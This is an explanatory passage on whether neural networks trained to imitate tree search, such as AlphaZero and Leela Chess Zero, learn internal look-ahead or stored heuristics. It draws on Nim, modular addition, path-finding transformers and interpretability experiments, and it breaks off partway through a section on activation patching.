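# Whether networks trained to imitate the outputs of explicit search learn to search internally

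## How a network is trained to imitate a search

In computer science, search means solving a problem by generating candidate answers, following each one up and comparing the results. A chess program searches when it tries a move, tries the replies to it and scores the resulting positions. This takes time because the number of continuations multiplies with each further move. A neural network, by contrast, is a large numerical function that turns an input into an output in a short, fixed time, using parameters that researchers have fitted to examples. Over the past decade, researchers have combined the two by using search to find good answers to many problems, then training a network to give the same answers quickly. This is a form of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a system that needs more computation. Programs built this way play Go and chess at superhuman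 strength. Researchers use closely related methods to train theorem provers on proofs found by search, and to train networks to output Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities of rival hypotheses given the data.

A network that reproduces the results of a search could run something like a small search of its own between input and output, or it could have stored a vast number of associations between kinds of position and kinds of good move. Which of these happens is an open question. Much of the experimental work on it concerns board games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) points out that chess has a particular advantage because engineers know how to write a chess engine by hand, so they know what sort of reasoning to look for inside a network.

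### Forward passes, policies and values

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The input, such as a board position encoded as numbers, goes through a fixed series of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network does as much computation to find an obvious recapture as to find a sacrifice whose benefit appears five moves later. The two main versions of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, had 39 and 79 layers in the main body of the network.

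In game programs, a policy network gives a probability for each available move, and a value network gives the position's expected result as a single number, which might run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Many programs now produce both outputs with one network that has a shared body and two output branches, called heads.

Neither output is a search, which needs a program around the network that plays moves on an imaginary board and records what it finds. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the classical design, a search function coupled to an evaluation function, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used this design. These classical programs used minimax, which examines every move as far ahead as time allows and assumes that each side will pick what is best for it. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples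 continuations and deliberately leaves many moves unexamined. Plaat recalls that this seemed odd to researchers who had grown up with minimax, since a move that looks harmless can lead to an attack many moves later, but it worked much better in Go.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move, and the node at its end is the resulting position. For each branch, the program stores a prior probability P (how promising the policy network rated the move before any search), a visit count N and a mean value Q. It runs hundreds or thousands of simulations. In AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, each simulation has four steps.

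1. Select. Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest Q + U, and does so again at each node until it arrives at a position that it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds a branch for every legal move in that position.
3. Evaluate. One forward pass of the network supplies the prior probabilities for the new branches and a value for the position.
4. Back up. The program carries the value back along the path to the root. Every branch on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all the evaluations made below it.

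The term U is an exploration bonus:

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the position, a is the move, c is a constant that sets how much the program explores, and the sum runs over all moves b from that position. The bonus is large for a move that the policy network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search tries the move more often, so Q counts for more.

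Take an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C. The policy network gives them 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and c is 1. Suppose that after nine simulations A has 3 visits and a mean value of 0.3, B has 4 visits and 0.1, and C has 2 visits and 0.1. The square root of nine is three, so the bonuses are 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 for A, 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24 for B and 0.2 × 3/3 = 0.20 for C. The sums come to 0.60, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tenth simulation goes down A. After a hundred visits the root might look like this:

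| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.40 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The three sums are almost equal because the move with the highest sum always gets the next visit, and each visit lowers that move's bonus. A and B began with the same prior, but A has three and a half times as many visits because the positions below it turned out better. C has a slightly higher value than B but only half as many visits, because the network gave it a lower prior. The visit counts therefore reflect both the network's output before the search and what the search found.

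The search also differs from minimax by averaging evaluations. A minimax program passes the value of the single best line up to the root, so if the evaluation of that line is badly wrong, the value at the root is too. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that averaging makes tree search suit neural networks, whose evaluations contain stray errors, because these errors tend to cancel over a large subtree.

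### From visit counts to a training target

The program can choose a move by taking the one with the most visits. To train a network, it turns the visit counts into a probability distribution by raising each count to the power 1/τ and dividing by the sum of the results, where τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1, each root move's probability is its share of the search's visits, which is 70/20/10 per cent in the example. This distribution is the plain visit-count target. At τ = ½ the example gives about 91/7/2 per cent, and as τ approaches zero, A's probability approaches 100 per cent.

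The network's own output for this position was 40/40/20. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, which multiplies each target share by the negative logarithm of the network's probability for that move and adds up the results:

−(0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.64 + 0.18 + 0.16 ≈ 0.99

The lowest possible loss for this target is about 0.80, which the network reaches when it outputs exactly 70/20/10. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. For a standard output layer, the slope of the loss with respect to each move's raw score is the output minus the target, so −0.3 for A, +0.2 for B and +0.1 for C. The step therefore pushes A's score up and the other two down, with C pushed half as hard as B. A single step changes little, but training repeats it over millions of positions. All positions share the same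 parameters, so a change that helps in one also alters the output in others. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it also makes it uncertain what algorithm the network ends up with.

### Expert iteration

A network that has learned from a search can improve that search, because better priors steer the simulations towards better moves. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned this loop into an algorithm they called expert iteration, in which the tree search is the expert and the network is the apprentice.

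1. Begin with some initial apprentice, and build an expert by letting the apprentice guide a tree search.
2. Let the apprentice play games against itself and collect positions from them.
3. Run the expert on each of these positions and record a target, such as the visit shares at the root.
4. Train a new apprentice to predict the targets.
5. Build a new expert around the new apprentice, and return to the second step.

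The expert uses a lot of computation to find strong lines in a single position, while the apprentice generalises those findings across positions and makes them available quickly. The speed of learning depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice that guides it, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on 9 by 9 Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a hexagonal grid and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. The first expert was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and used no network. It evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. They used it to label 100,000 positions and trained two networks, one on the move the search chose and one on the share of visits the search gave each move. Each network's top move differed from the search's in nearly half of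 the positions (47.0 per cent for the chosen-move network and 47.7 per cent for the visit-share network). But the visit-share network played better, by about 50 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the visit-share loss, which penalises confusing two moves only lightly when their visits are nearly equal, so training favours accuracy in positions where the choice matters.

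They then added three more batches of 100,000 positions, taken from games the apprentice had played, which gained a further 120 Elo. The resulting network, using a single forward pass per move, won 87 of 162 games against the search that had taught it, close enough to half that the difference could be chance. This result matters for the question of internal search because the teacher had simulated 10,000 games for each move, although the teacher, which used random playouts, was a weak searcher by later standards.

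The gains were much larger when the researchers fed the apprentice's probabilities into the search's selection formula. The new search beat the old one in 97 per cent of games. Evaluating the network made the search about twice as slow, but doubling the old search's simulations had produced a win rate of only 56 per cent. After further rounds, and with a value network added, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in the training. The final expert, which combined network and search, played MoHex 1.0, from a family of hand-built programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. It won 75.3 per cent of games when both sides ran 10,000 iterations, 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran 100,000, and 55.6 per cent when MoHex took four seconds per move, over six times as long as its opponent. The newer MoHex 2.0, which was not available for a match, was about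 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on an 11 by 11 board.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind arrived at the same loop independently in AlphaGo Zero, and then generalised it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as AlphaZero. A single network with parameters θ takes a position s and returns move probabilities **p** and a value v. The program plays against itself and picks every move by tree search. For each position it stores the position, the search's distribution over moves **π**, and, once the game is over, the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then minimises

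(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result of the game. The second is the cross-entropy from the worked example. The third keeps the parameters small (its c is unrelated to the exploration constant above). In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the search as improving the policy, and the training step as projecting the improved policy back onto what the network can represent. This description seems right, because a network of a given size may not be able to represent the search's choices exactly.

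For chess, AlphaZero started from random parameters and trained for nine hours on 44 million games, using 800 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero had used 1,600 simulations, and had replaced the network generating its games only when a newer one beat it by a margin of 55 per cent. Silver and colleagues dropped that test in AlphaZero and updated one network continually. Both programs also mixed random noise into the priors at the root so that the search might try any move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine used in much of the later evidence, also trains its policy on visit counts and its value on game results (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

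### What the labels leave out

The training data does not include the search tree. A search of 800 simulations can examine several hundred positions and store, for each one, a value, a set of priors and a record of which replies refuted which moves. The label keeps only one number for each legal move at the root. Anthony and colleagues note that in Hex, the summary of a whole search fits into well under a kilobyte. In the invented position above, the label would be 70/20/10 whether A wins a queen in two moves or leads to a slightly better endgame forty moves later, and no term in the loss rewards the network for computing why A is better.

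Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, distinguish records of a search by how much they preserve. A chosen move preserves only the final decision. A distribution over moves at the root also preserves the relative support for the alternatives, and stored continuations add the consequences on which the search based its comparison. Their method trains a language model on some of those continuations written out as text, so it is a form of training on search traces, which are written records of a search's steps. AlphaZero and expert iteration in Hex preserve no more of the search than the root distribution.

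The training data also contains some information about the future. The result z depends on the rest of the game, and the positions that followed are in the training set with their own labels. But AlphaGo Zero drew its batches at random from all positions in its latest 500,000 games, so a position and its successor were treated as unrelated examples, and in the Hex experiments each game contributed only one position. No label specifies a sequence of moves, so if a network trained in this way comes to represent one, gradient descent must have produced that representation because it helped to predict the root distribution or the result.

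### Look-ahead, search and pattern

A puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use illustrates what could be happening inside the network. White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

An explicit search is a program outside the network that generates, evaluates and compares continuations. Here it would place the knight on g6, generate the capture and then the rook move, register the mate, and pass the good value back to the root. It would also run some simulations on other first moves. By the end, most visits would be to the knight move, and the label would reflect this.

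Suppose that a network puts most of its probability on knight to g6 in one forward pass. It performs internal look-ahead if its activations represent the later rook move to h4 and the computation uses that representation to arrive at the knight move. A representation of the rook move that has no effect on the output would not be enough. Internal search is a stronger claim, because it also requires the network to represent at least one other continuation, such as one starting from a different first move, and the choice of the knight move to depend on a comparison between them. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction. They looked for look-ahead along a single line of play, and reserve the word "search" for comparing several.

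The network could also produce the same output by matching a multi-move pattern. It would associate certain features of the board (a knight within reach of g6, a black king on the h-file, a white rook that could give check there once the pawn has captured) with a high probability for the knight move, because the labels for similar training positions had many visits on similar sacrifices. One of these features, the rook check, concerns a later move, but the network matches the configuration without working out the sequence in this position. A network might also use a simpler association, favouring a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) purely from the geometry of the squares, and in many games it would be right.

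The boundary between pattern and look-ahead is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because a pattern that is general enough and combines with others begins to resemble a calculation. Still, look-ahead built from general knowledge of how pieces move should work on arrangements that were not in the training data, whereas a stored pattern should fail when its familiar features are missing.

Researchers disagree about whether this training produces look-ahead or heuristics. Some hold that imitation can produce look-ahead and has done so in Leela. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela looks ahead along single lines in some positions, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that it considers several lines. Others hold that imitation produces a very large collection of heuristics that, added together, happen to agree with the search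 on most positions. Studies suggesting that networks of this type add up the results of many shallow circuits give this view some support. The more cautious position is that the outputs leave the question open, because either mechanism could fit the same visit counts.

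## Why identical outputs do not reveal the algorithm

The cautious position follows from the way the training loss works. Let x be an input, y(x) the search's label for it, and f(x) the network's output. Training minimises

L(f) = the average, over training inputs x, of ℓ(y(x), f(x))

where ℓ is the cross-entropy or some other measure of error. The network enters this formula only through f(x). Two programs that give the same output on every training input therefore have exactly the same loss, even if one plays through thousands of continuations and the other reads its answer off a list. The loss is also indifferent to what either program would output on an input that never occurs in training. None of this depends on the labels being moves, and the same holds for a network trained on posteriors.

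### Three programs for Nim

Nim is small enough to work through completely. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters.

A minimax program solves this by looking ahead. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise. The empty board is lost, because the other player has just taken the last counter. The program tries each of the 12 legal moves, then every reply, and so on until the board is empty. The heaps can hold 0 to 3, 0 to 4 and 0 to 5 counters, so there are at most 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions. A program that stores its results needs to evaluate each position only once.

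One of the 12 moves reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. The opponent then has ten replies. The program finds that it can answer each by leaving either two equal heaps or heaps of 1, 2 and 3. A player who must move from two equal heaps loses, because the other player can copy each move in the other heap. A player facing 1, 2 and 3 has six moves, and the other player can answer each by leaving two equal heaps. So reducing 3 to 1 wins, and the same procedure shows that the other eleven moves lose.

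Charles Bouton published a method in 1901 that finds this move without any look-ahead. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and counts the 1s in each column. Under each column, the player writes 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, programmers write it as 3 xor 4 xor 5.

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
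| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum here is 010, or 2. A winning move makes the nim-sum zero by replacing one heap h with h xor 2, which must be smaller than h. For the three heaps, h xor 2 is 1, 6 and 7, and only the first is smaller than its heap, so the winning move is to reduce 3 to 1. The method works in every position, because some move always turns a non-zero nim-sum into zero, and any move from zero makes it non-zero by changing exactly one heap. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who leaves zero every time will eventually take the last counter.

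A third program could store the answers. Of the 120 positions, 18 are lost for the player to move, so a list of winning moves for the other 102 is enough. Suppose minimax supplies the training labels, and each label divides the probability equally among the winning moves, or among all legal moves if the position is lost. All three programs match these labels perfectly, so even training on every position would not separate them. A network trained on the labels could learn to look ahead, but it could also learn the nim-sum and reproduce the search's answers without representing any future moves.

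### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block made a more general version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. After the person replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

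Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The question about search needs only the weaker premise that a table and a reasoner could give the same responses, whichever view of intelligence is right. This premise covers every possible input, whereas the argument from the training loss covers only the training inputs.

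The obvious objection is that the table would be too large. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with about a hundred of them in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply seems fair for his purpose, but it does not apply to a trained network, which has a fixed number of parameters and has to fit on real hardware.

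Block also warns that rejecting the table as unintelligent does not mean intelligence requires human mental mechanisms. He imagines Martians who behave as humans do but have quite different mental mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Similarly, a network that is not a look-up table may still work differently from the search that trained it.

### What AlphaZero-style training learned from Nim

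These possibilities are theoretical, and training might favour one of them. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, applied AlphaZero-style training to Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game began with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger games added heaps of 11 and 13. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time, with a policy head and a value head. The search ran 50 simulations per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven.

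The networks did not learn the nim-sum. With five heaps, the value network correctly distinguished won from lost positions about 90 per cent of the time after 500 rounds of training. Its accuracy was a little over 60 per cent with six heaps and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing with seven. The policy network was far better than random with five heaps and almost indistinguishable from random with seven. Seven-heap Nim has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess, and a few lines of code that compute the nim-sum would play it perfectly.

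Even the five-heap network's successes looked like memorisation. In the opening position the winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9, and the policy network gave this move a probability of 97.9 per cent. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the 9. The policy network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, and the search had still not found the right move after more than four million simulations. The value network rated the position after taking eight at −0.99, or almost certainly lost. One step of look-ahead using these value estimates would have ruled the move out, so the policy did not come from such a look-ahead, at least in this position.

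Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it wins from the standard starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can steer games towards positions it knows. Their five- and six-heap agents kept gaining Elo against earlier versions of themselves, which is progress towards being a champion, but the accuracy figures show that the six-heap agent was far from being an expert.

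They blame parity, or whether a number is odd or even, which a player must work out for every column of the nim-sum. Changing one digit flips the answer, so if one heap is hidden, the rest of the board gives no information about who is winning. In chess, seeing half of the board would still help. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, but learning part of a parity calculation may not reduce the loss.

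Two control experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, the same training on five heaps gave a policy about twice as accurate. They also tried a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps, so the best strategy is always to take one counter. The network found this strategy within ten rounds. The second control is less convincing, because taking one counter is a much simpler rule even apart from not involving parity.

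The experiment also differs from pure imitation of a correct search, because the weak network itself guided the searches that produced its labels, and many of those labels were wrong. Zhou and Riis also did not test every architecture or setting. A network trained on perfect minimax labels might do better. But either of the general algorithms for Nim would have played well on all three boards, and training produced neither. We therefore have to consider partial and partly memorised solutions when asking what a network has learned.

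### Two algorithms for modular addition

Networks that solve a task completely can still differ in how they solve it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that totals wrap round at 59 as hours do at 12. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, use a mechanism called attention to move information between parts of the input. One network was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had its attention fixed so that it could not vary with the input. Both reached perfect accuracy and represented the numbers internally as points around circles.

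The standard transformer then treated each number as an angle and added the two angles, roughly as a person does when reading a clock. Because the network works with coordinates, it has to multiply features of one number by features of the other to do this. The network with fixed attention used a method that nobody had described before, which was to take the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every other total has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call the first method the Clock algorithm and the second the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

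The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores, where a and b are the inputs and w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score does not depend on c, so it does not change the ranking of the answers. But it shrinks all the scores when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the lines cross. The Pizza network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock network was perfectly accurate with three.

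Zhong and colleagues also used the extra factor to tell the networks apart. On each of the three main circles of the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, against about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The two networks gave the same answer to every problem, but their scores favoured it by different amounts. Visit-count targets, which cover every move, would penalise some such differences, though the three Nim programs show that even a full distribution can fail to determine the algorithm.

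Zhong and colleagues then trained networks on the same task while varying how much the attention could respond to the input and how wide the network was (how many numbers each layer uses to represent each part of the input). As the attention became more flexible, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and the switch came later in wider networks. Most of the networks that solved the task fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on held-out sums arranged the numbers in circles by a strict measure, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of the others for future work.

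Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one. If this is right, the two networks share a strategy but implement it with different arithmetic. Similarly, a network that compares several continuations would be searching in the sense that matters here, even if its computation looked nothing like a tree of visit counts.

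### Finding a path through a tree

Path-finding is closer to what game programs do. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on binary trees of 16 numbered nodes. A binary tree starts from a single root and splits into at most two branches at each node. The network received the root, a goal at the end of a branch, and a shuffled list of the connections, and had to output the path from root to goal, one node per forward pass. Only one such path exists in a tree, so the labels are the same whichever search algorithm produced them. After training on 150,000 trees, the network got the whole path right in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees.

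The network works backwards from the goal, although one might guess that it starts from the root, tries the branches and abandons the dead ends. A node can have two children but only one parent, so climbing from the goal to the root involves no choices. The first layer labels each node with its parent, and each later layer can climb one level, so the network can take five steps in a single pass.

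Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with a method called causal scrubbing. If a layer encodes, for example, the node three levels above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that position. They made such swaps throughout the network, and the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance for paths of up to five steps.

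For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at input positions whose own information it no longer needs, then joins them. Replacing the stored partial paths with ones from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little on paths of five, but a large effect on longer ones. The network also has a cruder fallback, which raises the probability of any child of the current node that is not itself a dead end.

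By the definitions used for chess, the climb from the goal is internal look-ahead but not internal search, since it does not compare branches. The fallback is a heuristic. The network therefore combines several mechanisms, and which one determines the output depends on how far away the goal is. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the connections from the ends of the branches up to the root, although early checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

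### What narrows the candidates

The argument from the loss treats all programs with the same outputs alike, but a real network has a particular architecture and training, and researchers can test it on inputs it has not seen. In Nim, a list of answers for boards up to 3, 4 and 5 has no entry for 3, 4 and 6. The nim-sum of that position is 1, so the winning move is to reduce 3 to 2, and minimax gives the same answer. A network that finds the move has not simply stored the list, but it could be using either the nim-sum or minimax. Similarly, the 99.7 per cent score on new trees is evidence that the network did not just store trees, but it does not show whether the network works forwards or backwards. The Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms, and both passed the test on held-out sums.

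Failure on unfamiliar inputs is also hard to interpret, because a network might look ahead correctly and then misjudge the position it reaches. Comparing the network's own outputs can help. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. The policy network put 50.4 per cent on a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent on the winning one, but the value network gave White a 90.3 per cent chance after the winning move and 18.4 per cent after the losing one. As in the five-heap position, the network could evaluate the outcome of each move, but its policy did not reflect those evaluations. This suggests that the policy computation did not compare the moves in that position, but it does not show what happens in more ordinary ones.

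Limits on memory rule out the largest tables. Even an unbranched chain of sixteen nodes with a fixed root can be numbered in more than a trillion ways, so a network with 1.2 million parameters cannot store an answer for every tree. But a network can also store associations with parts of an input, each of which may apply to an enormous number of inputs. Block raised this possibility when he suggested that a machine with a relatively small stock of stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in a test. The multi-move patterns that some researchers expect to find in chess networks are compressed in this way, so limits on memory do not rule them out.

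The number of layers limits how many steps a network can carry out one after another. AlphaZero's search used hundreds of forward passes for each move, so a single pass cannot repeat the search that trained it. A smaller search could fit, since a layer can do many computations at once. In 3-4-5 Nim, whether a position is won depends only on positions with fewer counters, so a network could work out all 120 positions in at most 12 rounds by handling positions with the same number of counters together. The tree network got past its five-step limit by climbing from several places in parallel. A network can also carry out more steps in sequence if it writes down intermediate steps, and *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies whether a one-layer transformer can solve the same tree task that way.

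Gradient descent may reach one program much more easily than another with equal loss, and the shorter program is not always the easier one to reach, as the nim-sum shows. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts Neel Nanda and colleagues' finding that a network trained on modular addition first memorises, then forms the general circuit, and then goes through a clean-up phase, so a network stopped early may contain a different algorithm from one trained for longer. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to learn highly parallel strategies on tasks that involve search or planning. But researchers have mostly learned about these tendencies by examining networks after training, and in modular addition a change of width was enough to alter which algorithm appeared, so it would be rash to use them to predict what a chess network does. Zhong and Brinkmann identified the algorithms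 in their networks by altering internal representations and measuring the effect on the output, and Jenner and colleagues used the same method on Leela.

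## The case that imitation produces internal look-ahead

Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions by the usual estimates, so a network with a hundred million parameters can store answers for almost none of them. It can handle far more of them by learning which features are associated with good moves. But in a sharp position, one pawn on a different square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder, and a set of associations would need an exception for every such detail. Because the rules for moving pieces are the same in every position, a network that could look ahead by applying them would get many of the exceptions right without having stored them, which would lower its loss.

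### Why internal search might pay

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this argument. It examines when training would produce a mesa-optimiser, the paper's term for a trained system that itself searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Internal search in chess would not need an explicitly represented objective.

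One argument is that performing well in an environment takes a minimum amount of selection among possible policies, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Training can do this selection by tuning heuristics, which then have to work in every situation the network might meet. The trained network can also do some of the selection at run time, when it only has to find a good action for the current situation.

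Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. Producing a network that supplies x bits of its own at run time uses up f(x) of these, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. To see how the answer depends on N, take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², both invented for the purpose.

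| Situations N | Best x | Bits per situation at the best x | Bits per situation if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Internal search adds almost nothing to well-tuned heuristics when there are ten situations, but when there are a thousand, training is best devoted entirely to the ability to search.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from compression. A procedure for finding a path through any maze takes fewer words to describe than a turn-by-turn route through one long maze. If training favours programs with short descriptions, it might find the general procedure even when the training data contains only one maze. Chess, Go and shogi have a vast number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought an ordinary reinforcement-learning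 network that could play chess well would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally.

The toy model probably overstates the case for internal look-ahead in chess. Its N situations have nothing in common, but a chess habit such as not leaving the queen undefended helps in millions of positions, so training does not have to divide its effort N ways. Hubinger and colleagues say the model relies on many questionable simplifications.

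They also list conditions that make learned search more or less likely. Gradient descent must be able to reach the search algorithm through a series of small improvements, which is hard if a partly formed search performs no better than none. The nim-sum seems to have been out of reach for a similar reason. A large network and a bias towards simple programs make search more likely. Too little memory for intermediate results makes it less likely, as does a limit on running time, which favours heuristics computed in advance during training. Giving the network an external search also makes an internal one less necessary.

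Leela Chess Zero meets some of these conditions. Its network is large and chess is very diverse, but the number of layers is fixed, nothing carries over from one forward pass to the next, and in normal use the network runs inside a tree search. But its training targets come from that kind of search, so training penalizes the network wherever its own output falls short of the search's result. Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks of their time to consist of heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. Their argument makes look-ahead in Leela plausible but does not show that it occurs, and Jenner and colleagues looked for it inside the network.

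### The network and the puzzles

The Leela network under study has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the small version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. Its developers used supervised learning to train it to imitate searches guided by an earlier network. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network, with no search, has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess website Lichess.

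The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate part of the input. Every square has its own list of 768 numbers, which each layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. At the end, the network computes a move's score from the numbers on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to examine.

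They needed positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter and in which they knew what the network ought to be looking ahead to. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second. They then applied three filters:

- They dropped a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10 per cent to any of the solver's moves, since simple heuristics might be enough to find it.
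- They dropped it if Leela gave less than 50 per cent to any of the solver's moves, since a network that misses the best line has no reason to represent it.
- They dropped it if the weak network gave less than 50 per cent to the opponent's reply, because the third move is predictable only if the reply is.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) remained. Cruz, who later reused the set, reports the weak network's two thresholds as 5 and 70 per cent, so the exact settings are uncertain.

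Because the selection was so severe, the results apply largely to unusual positions. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, so the selection is less of a problem for them. They filtered on the networks' outputs and chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, without tuning them on any measurement of Leela's internals. But the experiments provide little evidence about quiet positions. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead is always going on, because a network probably cannot easily switch off whole circuits, but that it often has no influence because heuristics already give the right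 answer.

### Patching the squares of later moves

Activation patching measures how much a network's output depends on one part of its internal state. The researchers run the network on the original puzzle and on a slightly altered version, called the corrupted position. They then run the original again, but after one layer they replace the numbers at one square with those from the corrupted run and let the remaining layers run as normal. If the network now gives the right move a much lower probability, its choice depended on information in the original numbers at that square.

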